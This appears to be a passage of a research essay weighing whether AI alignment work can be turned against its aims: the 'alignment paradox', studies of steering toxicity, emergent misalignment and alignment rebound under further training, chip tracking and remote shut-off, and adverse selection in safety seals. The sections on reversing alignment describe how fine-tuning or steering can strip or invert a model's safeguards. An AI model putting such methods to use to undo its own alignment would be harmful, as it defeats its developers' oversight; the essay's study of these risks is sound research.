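An AI workforce that obeys a plotter and one that refuses could be equally well aligned, since each does what somebody intended. The techniques that make an AI obey can also raise the reliability of its refusals from 50% to 95%. Better alignment therefore helps the plotter only if the plotter, or someone the plotter can pressure, decides what the AI is aligned with.

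### The alignment paradox

The other argument does not need a malicious owner. West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, claim that the better developers align a model with one set of values, the easier they may make it for an adversary to realign it with the opposite values. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. A model must know what is bad in order to know what is good. Developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad behaviour, as the word "harmlessness" suggests.
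2. Alignment training sharpens the model's distinction between the two, and separates it from everything else the model has learned.
3. Once the distinction stands apart, an adversary may be able to reverse it and leave the model's other abilities intact.

A stereo is a rough analogy. If one knob controls only the bass, the owner can turn the bass down without spoiling the music, and a vandal can turn it up just as easily. If the knob also changed the volume and balance, neither could adjust the bass without side effects.

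West and Aydin use "misalign" to mean realigning a model with opposing values, whichever side is right. So the paradox would also apply to a model that a censor had aligned very well, and a dissident might find that model easy to misalign.

West and Aydin's article, published in *Communications of the ACM* in March 2025, is an opinion column. It illustrates the idea with examples and cites earlier work in support, but it reports no experiment showing that better-aligned models are easier to reverse. West and Aydin say only that better alignment "may" make reversal easier, and they ask other researchers to formalise the paradox and study it systematically. They also concede that a single scale from good to bad is a simplification, because different groups of users can hold opposing values.

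The paradox holds only if better alignment makes a model easier for attackers to reverse, so a successful jailbreak is not in itself evidence for it.

### The inverted toxicity predictor

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues described reversing a safety tool in a program that their company used to design medicines. The program proposed new molecules, and it normally used a toxicity predictor to avoid those likely to poison a patient. To explore misuse, the team made it favour toxicity instead. It then proposed many molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The team worked only on a computer and did not make the substances.

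Repurposing the predictor changed only how its result was used. A more accurate predictor would have served both purposes better, so the case supports the idea that a tool for recognising harm can help someone pursue it.

The drug program is weaker evidence about the alignment of language models. It had an explicit score for toxicity, and its developers had always decided whether a high score counted for or against a molecule. A language model's sense of good and bad is spread through its internal activity, and West and Aydin need to show that alignment training gathers it into something as easy to reverse. The drug program's own developers also reversed it with full access, so the case fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's worry about designers at least as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite the case as evidence that some AI systems can already predict new highly toxic chemicals.

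### Testing the paradox

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from research on making models less offensive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether a model that has read more abusive text is easier to steer away from abuse. They began with a tiny artificial model that had to store 12 patterns in a space of four dimensions, so the patterns had to overlap. They measured the overlap, or entanglement, of each pattern as

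E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, taken over every other pattern j

where v(i) is a direction of length one that represents pattern i inside the model. A value of 0 means that the model can change the pattern without affecting any other. A value of 1 means that the pattern lies along the same line as another, so that changing one changes both. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As Li and colleagues added examples of them, the entanglement fell towards the average.

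Li and colleagues then trained language models with about a billion parameters. All the models were trained on the same clean web text, and some were also trained on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum used as a source of almost entirely toxic text. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25%. They tested how well a simple classifier could tell toxic text from harmless text using only a model's internal activity. The classifier was, on average, about one percentage point more accurate with the 25% model than with the model trained on no 4chan posts. That difference is small, but the 25% model also had more components that specialised in toxicity, which are the ones that matter for steering.

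Without steering, the models trained on more 4chan posts produced more toxic text. When Li and colleagues steered the models away from toxicity, output became less toxic as the share of 4chan posts rose to a certain point, then more toxic as it rose further.

This supports West and Aydin's third step, since a cleaner distinction did make behaviour easier to change. Li and colleagues were steering towards less toxicity, but representation engineering can push a trait either way, so a cleaner distinction would plausibly make it easier to steer towards more toxicity too. The experiment does not support the second step, because the cleaner distinction came from training on abusive text rather than from alignment training. Before steering, the models with the cleaner distinction also behaved worse than the others, so a model can distinguish good from bad clearly without tending to behave well.

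A test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) bears on the first step, that knowing good requires knowing bad. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions in which one answer was typical of a misaligned AI, such as one that seeks power or deceives people. The model chose that answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose.

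So a well-behaved model can recognise bad behaviour almost perfectly, at least in easy cases. The researchers ran the test to confirm that the bad answers were obvious. But the model was answering a question about misaligned AI, and nothing in the result suggests that its values had changed. The result also doesn't show that alignment training taught the model to tell good behaviour from bad, since it could have learned this from ordinary text about crime, fiction and politics.

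*Alignment Pretraining* also confirms emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow examples of harmful behaviour starts to behave badly in general. On the same kind of questions, such training substantially increased the share of misaligned answers. This fits the idea that a model's good and bad behaviours are linked, so that changing its behaviour in one area changes it in others. To support the paradox, a study would also have to show that better-aligned models are *more* prone to emergent misalignment.

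### Models that spring back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing models by how thoroughly developers have aligned them. It reports that aligned models tend to return to their earlier behaviour when trained further, and that more deeply aligned models return faster, which it calls rebound.

Ji and colleagues attribute this to the difference in the amount of data. A model first learns from a large body of text (pre-training) and then from a much smaller set of alignment examples. They treat the model as a way of compressing both sets and ask how a little new training affects the compression of each. They prove that the model's fit to the alignment data worsens faster than its fit to the pre-training data, roughly in proportion to how many times larger the pre-training set is. If it is 10,000 times larger, the fit to the alignment data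 worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast.

They compare pre-training and alignment to a stiff spring and a weak spring joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the stiff spring hardly stretches and the weak one takes up most of the movement.

The experiments follow the same pattern. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models trained on more good examples did better at first but deteriorated faster when later trained on bad ones. Larger models showed a stronger rebound. These findings appear to illustrate the paradox, and they are the best evidence that deeper alignment can have a drawback.

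However, these models go back to what they were before alignment, whereas in West and Aydin's paradox the model adopts the opposite values. An attacker who only wants a model without alignment may not need to reverse the alignment at all, since some developers also publish the pre-trained version.

A faster decline also doesn't mean that an attacker needs less effort. Suppose one model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, a better-aligned one gives them 2% of the time, and the same further training brings both to 40%. The better-aligned model got worse faster, by 38 percentage points rather than 30, but it was never the more harmful of the two. Similarly, an ideal spring pulled twice as far moves back twice as fast but takes just as long to return. The decline would support the paradox only if the better-aligned model reached some level of harm sooner than the other.

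A simpler explanation for much of this fragility is that alignment is shallow. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe current feedback training as producing something like a "shallow behavioral gloss" that a little more training can overwrite. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that alignment methods bypass the mechanism that produces toxic text and leave it in place. If shallow alignment is the main cause, deeper alignment would make attacks harder.

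Comparisons between commercial models weakly support the same conclusion. When Liu and colleagues tested reworded political requests, Claude and Gemini dropped their refusals much less often than the Chinese models did. One might expect the opposite if stronger safety training made models easier to turn toward opposing values. But these models differ in many other ways, and whether a model drops a refusal is a narrower question than whether it would adopt opposing values.

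### Safeguards that resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a safeguard hard to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes doing this for models with public weights by filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data. An attacker who removes such a model's refusals gains little, because the model never learned the material.

For dangerous facts, this method weakens the paradox considerably. It makes a model safer without giving it a sharper sense of what it must not say, so West and Aydin's second step does not apply. The method is much less suited to values. A model can be a good assistant without knowing how to make a nerve agent, but it could hardly be honest without any idea of what a lie is. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity. A model that has to recognise threats or insults to avoid them needs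 examples of them in its training data, and the resulting knowledge carries whatever risk of reversal the paradox describes.

Resistance to tampering doesn't protect against a malicious developer, who chooses the training data. It could even make that problem worse, because it preserves the developer's choice of values, whether good or bad. Users would find it as hard to restore information removed by a censor as to restore a weapons recipe removed for safety.

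### Where each argument is weakest

The premise most open to doubt in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument is that alignment techniques give a malicious controller a degree of control they would otherwise lack. Nearly every customer wants an AI that does as it is told, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that companies earn more by aligning models with their users. Even without safety research, companies would still have a strong commercial reason to make their systems obedient. Safety research may bring that control sooner or make it more precise, but nobody has measured by how much.

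Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument is weakest where it assumes that AI can replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs. The AI must replace the specific people who could stop the plot, not just a large number of people, and these include soldiers and police who do physical work. The assumption is already more plausible for officials and analysts, and it will become more plausible for soldiers and police if robots improve.

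The weakest step in the alignment paradox is the claim that better alignment sharpens a model's distinction between good and bad. One experiment found some evidence that a sharper distinction makes a model easier to steer, but the sharpness in that experiment came from exposure to toxic text. To test the claim, researchers would have to align copies of one model to different degrees and measure how much effort it takes to make each copy behave equally badly without damaging its other abilities. If the best-aligned copy took the least effort, West and Aydin would be right.

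## Verification tools used for spying, sabotage and control

Verification tools can show a country what a rival is doing with AI, but an inspector who enters a data centre to count its chips will also see the guards, the power supply and the names of the customers, and could pass this information to someone planning a theft or an attack. Some tools also let a regulator switch off the chips of anyone who cheats, and the regulator can use the same power against operators who follow the rules.

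### Why states refuse inspections

Agreements to stop an arms race are rare, even though they would save both sides money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse inspections because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help an attack. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating by the other, incomplete because a state can show that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in.

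In their model, state A offers concessions to state B, and B promises not to build a certain weapon. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, B has reason to keep its promise when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where k is the cost of trying to build the weapon, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period, G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished it, and S is the most that A can offer for compliance. The remaining quantity, τ, is the chance that A's monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose, since A will withdraw it on detecting the attempt or on seeing the finished weapon.

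Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ = 0.1, G = 80, k = 1 and S = 10. B then gains 7 by cheating, and A can deter B only if τ is at least two-thirds.

Inspection also has an upper limit. The more A's inspectors see, the better A would do in a war, and at some point A would gain more by exploiting its knowledge than by keeping the deal. If that point comes when τ reaches 0.8, any level of inspection between two-thirds and 0.8 will satisfy both sides. If it comes at 0.5, no level will, and both sides will keep paying for an arms race they would rather end.

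If inspection revealed only whether B was cheating, the upper limit would disappear. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because inspectors could look more closely until cheating was no longer worthwhile. This is a strong reason to design tools that detect cheating but reveal less about anything else.

The paper's historical cases fit its model fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain objected, partly because inspectors would have discovered how far its stocks of war material had run down. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept the same inspections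 at home.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their case studies account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off came up somewhere in each of these arms races, but it didn't necessarily cause all of that spending.

They do not discuss AI, but two of the factors that worsen the trade-off in their account apply to it. One is that the weapon closely resembles civilian goods, as when the same chips can train a cyberweapon or a shopping recommender. The other is that the site contains unrelated secrets, which in a data centre include customers' data and often the weights of valuable models. Very large data centres are at least hard to hide, so a rival might count those by satellite without anyone's consent.

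### Espionage through the UN inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had destroyed its long-range missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. At the same time, the United States was secretly helping Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents try to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the office responsible for both hiding weapons and protecting Saddam. In captured recordings, his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

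Saddam's suspicion was partly correct. In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages sent by Iraq's security services. The Americans gave UNSCOM the parts about weapons and kept the rest, according to *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* in Arms Control Today. Newspapers reported that the intercepted information had helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that officials described the intelligence as a byproduct of the inspectors' mission.

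That explanation would not cover a second operation, which Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post two months later. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and in 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio. Gellman wrote that the American technicians who installed the radio link were intelligence operatives, and that they also used it to listen to ordinary military communications. UNSCOM's chairmen did not know about this. The material had little to do with banned weapons, and one inspector said the commission had no interest in an Iraqi army corps's troop rotations.

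The evidence for this second operation is good but not conclusive. Gellman relied on documents and unnamed government employees. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, said he didn't believe the story, because Iraqi agents were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman acknowledged intelligence gathering but would not discuss whether it had been concealed from UNSCOM. The CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department declined to repeat earlier categorical denials.

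If Gellman was right, the inspections gave the United States a new incentive to spy, not just cover for spying it would have done anyway. Aircraft and satellites had trouble picking up the signals, so the camera network offered access they did not. Officials told Gellman they had weighed the risk of discrediting arms inspections and decided to take it. Most of the harm would have fallen on others, including any country that later wanted to rely on inspectors.

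Iraq had ended the inspections before these reports appeared, so the reports cannot have caused the breakdown, but they did make inspections harder to restart. A UN panel recommended even more intrusive monitoring, with inspectors employed by the UN wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). Neutral inspectors would be less likely to work for a foreign government. But Coe and Vaynman point out that a state may still fear that its enemy has infiltrated the inspection team, or that inspectors will fail to report cheating when they find it.

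### What a chip could reveal

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions by shipping chips through other countries. The bureau that enforces export controls has too few resources to track these shipments, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Some legislators therefore want location verification built into the chips.

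The simplest form of help is a location check, in which a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This can rule out a distant country but can't identify a building. But anyone who collects the results for thousands of chips gets a rough map of where other countries keep their computing power.

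A location check also cannot identify who is using the chips. A data centre in Malaysia could rent its servers to a Chinese company without moving any of them. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) describes a rule on such remote access that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres must also investigate who owns or controls their customers. Location checks don't provide that information, so the rule creates demand for tools that reveal more than location.

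Usage reporting is one tool that could be misused for spying. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, already offers customers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, it collects data on processor load, memory traffic, power use, temperature and errors. Operators use this data to find idle or faulty equipment. A competitor who obtained it might guess from several weeks of steady heavy use that someone was training a large model.

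Remote disabling could let a licensing authority stop a smuggled chip from working, but anyone who controlled or stole the mechanism could stop legitimate chips too.

| Mechanism | Intended use | What else it gives the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Showing that a chip is where its licence allows | A map of computing sites |
| Usage reporting | Showing how hard chips are working | Clues to customers' projects and schedules |
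| Remote disabling | Stopping unlicensed chips | The ability to stop licensed ones |

### The dispute over tracking and shut-off

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for locating exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. In May 2025, he and other members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which focuses on detecting smuggling.

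China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that summer over the H20, a chip it sold in China. The regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). The accusation is not evidence that the H20 had these functions, but the regulator's concern about future chips had more basis. Within days, White House adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed in an interview that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips to improve location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025).

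Nvidia answered both governments in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that its chips contained any such features and objected to adding them. Nvidia argued that any built-in means of shutting down a chip would be a single weak point that hackers and hostile states could exploit. It said the damage could be widespread, because its processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as data centres, and that customers would stop trusting American technology. Nvidia did accept optional software that users control, but it compared a permanent mechanism in the hardware to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

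Its historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and whose keys the government could obtain. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, but the best-known one, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users prevent the government's access. It did not give outsiders access, so it is poor evidence that hackers would exploit a shut-off mechanism.

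People who design or promote chip controls reply that verification does not require a secret backdoor. Aarne, Fist and Withers made this case in *Secure, Governable Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2024), proposing openly documented mechanisms such as operating licences that expire unless an authority renews them. Open documentation addresses the complaint about secrecy, but the complaint about power remains because the authority can still stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence.

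The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, responds to a different objection, that tracking may not work. It says that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100, and that chips already report their temperature and power use, so reporting location would be a small addition. It adds that the Act requires no particular technology, and that owners of offline systems could choose audits instead.

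The text of the Act supports this last reply. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House committee on China described it as a location verification measure, but ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version does not require manufacturers to include tracking technology or remote shut-off. Periodic audits at the customer's site are one of the options. Most of Nvidia's August 2025 objections therefore concern features that the committee's bill does not require.

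Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspectors should arrive without warning because smugglers could move chips before a periodic audit. This is true, but surprise visits would also show inspectors more of what the owner wants to keep private. American negotiators ran into the same problem when they proposed inspections anywhere at any time.

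Nvidia's position has changed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Foster said that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could of course track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could prove the location of their chips to American export inspectors. More than 100,000 processors are already covered, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines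 attached*.

The Act was close to passing by early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill on 3 December. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

None of these accounts documents anyone using chip tracking to spy on a customer or shutting down a chip for political reasons, so the danger remains a prediction. But even without proof, a government that suspects foreign chips will report on it has a reason to buy other chips or make its own, and neither would carry the safeguard.

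### The breach of American wiretap systems

Telephone wiretapping is a stronger precedent than the one Nvidia cited. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen to calls. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several companies' networks and might have reached the systems that handle these orders.

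The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed much of the story in a joint statement that November. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics. They had also copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

The misuse in this case happened, but it is less clear how much of it the wiretap requirement caused. Telephone companies keep call records for billing, and those records alone would attract a foreign intelligence service. Police were also tapping phones long before 1994, but the law added a standard means of access in every company's network. Spies especially value information about who is under surveillance because it can reveal which of their agents the FBI has discovered.

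The breach supports Nvidia's claim that a system built for authorised users may end up serving others. It is less relevant to location checks, because a stolen location report exposes only a chip's rough location, not conversations as a wiretap does. The comparison is much closer for remote disabling, which would let an intruder do damage directly.

### How a tool's scope grows

An authorised user can also misuse a verification tool by making it search for more than it was built to find. The best-known warning about this concerns a plan Apple announced in August 2021. Before uploading a photograph to Apple's online storage, an iPhone would calculate a digital fingerprint of the picture and compare it with fingerprints of known child abuse images. The tool was designed to reveal only what it was checking for. Apple would learn nothing about pictures that did not match, and its staff would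 review an account only after about 30 matches.

Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers attacked the idea two months later in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They argued that the technology is not limited to finding images of child abuse. The phone only compares fingerprints of pictures, so a new list would make it search for terrorist propaganda or political cartoons. Users could not detect the change, because a fingerprint does not reveal the image behind it. Only the company's policy would prevent it, and a government can pressure the company or pass a law. Scanning on the device would also reach material that people had never sent to anyone.

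Apple replied that it would refuse such demands and would use only fingerprints supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two countries. That would have stopped a single government from secretly adding images, but not two governments acting together or one that openly changed the law. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. Because the system never ran, the absence of the extension that Abelson and colleagues feared is weak evidence either way.

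Other tools have also been extended beyond their original purpose. The British telecoms company BT built a filter called Cleanfeed to block child abuse websites, and in 2011 the High Court in London ordered it to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that film studios accused of piracy. Because the filter already existed, the studios could seek to use it for a new purpose, and BT could not plausibly claim that it was unable to block the site. But the court heard the case in public and BT could contest it, so this wider use was not clearly a misuse.

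In Iraq the change was less open. Time described a "slow slide into espionage" in which obstructed inspectors turned from monitoring to spying to find what Iraq was hiding. Each step at first served the original purpose of the inspections, but eventually the Americans were also collecting information unrelated to that purpose.

Fleet Intelligence also expanded. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as an optional service and less than two years later was requiring some customers to use it. The company had relied on the distinction between optional software and compulsory controls when it rejected kill switches in August 2025. The new requirement is far milder than a kill switch, and it serves a published law. But Nvidia made the change quickly once it had the software in place and Congress was asking questions.

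### Proving one fact and nothing else

The most successful arms inspections were designed to answer a narrow question. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the United States needed to know whether a Soviet factory was still producing a banned type. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of that type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. Negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they accepted this because a treaty needs only enough detection to make cheating not worthwhile.

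AI chips can already use attestation to show that they are genuine and unaltered. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. The chip measures the software that controls it, signs the result with the key and sends it to a checker, who compares it with a list of approved versions. The checker sees none of the customer's data. Fleet Intelligence offers this for Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program that runs on customers' servers can read data but not change anything, and Nvidia has published its code.

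The service sends usage readings to a cloud system that Nvidia runs, though an export inspector needs only the chip's identity and location. Nvidia also supplies the certificates that the checks depend on, so a foreign government has to trust an American company. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will establish a chip's location during an audit.

A zero-knowledge proof would reveal less, because it uses mathematics to convince someone that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. A company could use one to show that a model with approved weights produced a given answer, while keeping the weights secret. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported producing such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is fast enough for occasional spot checks, but far too slow for every answer a commercial service gives.

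Even a perfect proof stops protecting secrets if the checker can change the question. Suppose a chip gives a yes-or-no answer about whether it is inside a certain area. If the area is always Malaysia, the answers reveal very little, but a checker who can redraw the area each time can pick out one location from a million with 20 questions, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The chip's owner therefore needs a say in which questions it will answer, and a way to notice when someone changes them.

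Narrow questions also don't address undeclared chips or limit what the checker does with the answer. An authority that learns only that a chip has left its licensed country can still cut off a whole company or country from future supplies.

A second function hidden in the inspection equipment is the hardest thing to rule out. In Gellman's account, the video link in Iraq gave inspectors almost immediate pictures of distant sites, as intended, while also serving American intelligence. The inspected side can protect itself by taking the equipment apart or building its own, but the inspectors must then worry that the equipment has been altered to hide cheating. Even taking it apart may not reveal the hidden function. Iraqi agents had dismantled the relay stations many times and, if Gellman's sources were right, had missed the antennas.

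## Safety seals and shared safeguards as targets

Few customers can inspect an AI system themselves, so most rely on a certificate or badge from someone who has. Once customers recognise and trust a badge, the companies with the most to hide gain the most from displaying it. Wide use also makes a safeguard a more rewarding target for attackers.

### How a seal can become a bad sign

Suppose 1,000 vendors sell AI systems and 100 of them are unsafe. A test passes 90% of the safe vendors that apply for a seal and 20% of the unsafe ones. If every vendor applies, 810 safe vendors and 20 unsafe ones get the seal, so only 2.4% of certified vendors are unsafe.

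Now suppose every unsafe vendor applies but only a fifth of the safe ones do. The test certifies 162 safe vendors and the same 20 unsafe ones, so 11% of certified vendors are unsafe, compared with 9.8% of those without the seal. The test is as accurate as before, but customers would do slightly better to choose a vendor without the seal.

Safe vendors might not apply for a safety seal because the test costs money and their customers already trust them. Unsafe vendors have more reason to pay if buyers would otherwise avoid them. Economists call this adverse selection, where the people who most want a deal are those the other side would least want to deal with.

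Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, uses Bayes' rule to work out when a seal should raise a customer's confidence. The condition is

P(seal | safe) > P(seal | unsafe)

Each side is the chance that a vendor applies times the chance that it passes. In the example the right side is 0.2, so the seal is informative only if more than 22% of safe vendors apply. With a stricter test, the seal would stay informative under much worse selection. If the test passed only 5% of unsafe vendors, and a fifth of the safe ones applied as before, 3% of certified vendors would be unsafe.

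Repeated attempts weaken a test too. An unsafe vendor with a 20% chance of passing has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent tries. Something similar has happened with rankings of AI models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. The votes measure preference, not safety, but a developer could pick the best of many safety results in the same way.

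### The TRUSTe privacy seal

In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged websites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' own descriptions of their practices.

Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with other sites among roughly half a million of the most popular on the web. He judged their safety with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that used automated programs to test sites. The programs entered a new email address in each form they found, to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each download on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

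Of the 924 popular sites with the seal, 50 failed these checks (5.4%), compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without it (2.5%). The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads, which makes it less likely that certified sites failed more often simply because they were more complex and had more ways to fail. One certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that got onto people's computers without their consent and resisted removal by posing as a printer driver.

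The seal also seems to have attracted worse sites as it became better known. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 failed the checks, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman judged past members by their current behaviour, so the trend reflects which sites joined, not changes in members' behaviour. In an earlier post, Edelman (2006) explained that the seal attracts dubious sites because users who have seen it on dozens of legitimate sites will be more willing to buy from a dubious site that displays it. He added that certifiers earned a fee for each seal they issued and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

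TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman's figures. A site that starts far below average can improve and still be below average, and the 12% that failed were not necessarily the applicants TRUSTe should have turned away.

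A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's privacy rules did not restrict spyware or the number of emails a site could send, so a site could obey them all and still fail SiteAdvisor's checks. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that ordinary users don't know the rules and treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. If he is right, the seal could mislead people even when TRUSTe applied its rules perfectly.

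The competing BBBOnLine seal did better. Only 3 of its 287 popular sites failed (1%), although the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Applicants had to join a local Better Business Bureau and meet its requirements, and BBBOnLine examined them in more detail. But it reported only 631 certificates, built up a backlog, and later closed the programme to new applicants. Careful checking may make a seal informative but also too slow and expensive to spread, which leaves the market to seals with less thorough checks.

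In theory, customers should learn to ignore a worthless seal, and companies should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that seals survive because some users learn slowly and others never learn. He did not measure how many people trusted a bad site because of its seal. A company can test a seal's effect on visitors by showing it to only some of them, and hundreds of companies renewed year after year. That suggests the seal was worth something to them, though it doesn't show how much of that value came from deception.

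### What is known about AI audits

There is less evidence about the quality of AI audits. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these audits, and they found 18. Many of the other employers may not use such tools, and some may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, since employers make that judgment themselves.

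An employer with an embarrassing audit result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. The few published audits may therefore be better than the typical one, which could make hiring tools in general look fairer than they are, and an outsider can't tell by how much. The TRUSTe problem was different, because there the bad sites sought the seal.

### The browser padlock

For years, web browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, which encrypts the data passing between browser and site. The padlock did not show whether the site's owner was honest, but 80% of consumers in a survey by the security company PhishLabs took a green padlock and HTTPS to mean that a site was secure or legitimate, according to NetSec.news' *Rise in HTTPS Phishing Websites Detected*.

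Phishing sites imitate banks and other companies to steal passwords and financial details. Fewer than 5% of them used HTTPS at the end of 2016, according to NetSec.news' *Anti-Phishing Working Group Publishes Q2, 2018 Phishing Trends Report*. The share reached 83% in early 2021, according to the industry's Anti-Phishing Working Group in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021*.

Some criminals probably adopted encryption to exploit people's trust in the padlock. PhishLabs found at one point that HTTPS phishing sites were increasing faster than legitimate HTTPS sites. But Global Security Mag's *Phishing of SaaS and Webmail Brands Surpasses Phishing Attacks on Payment Brands* reports that PhishLabs also gave more ordinary reasons for the rise. Certificates had become free and easy to create, browsers had begun to warn users about sites without encryption, and most phishing pages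 sat on legitimate sites that criminals had hacked. A hacked site may already have had a padlock, in which case the criminal did not need to obtain one.

The type of certificate is better evidence of what criminals can get. In early 2021, 94.5% of the certificates on phishing sites were of the weakest type, which confirms the domain name but not who is using it. PhishLabs found 11 phishing sites with the strictest type, all of them legitimate sites that had been hacked. The stricter check seems to have kept criminals from obtaining those certificates directly, although they had little reason to try when a free certificate also produced a padlock.

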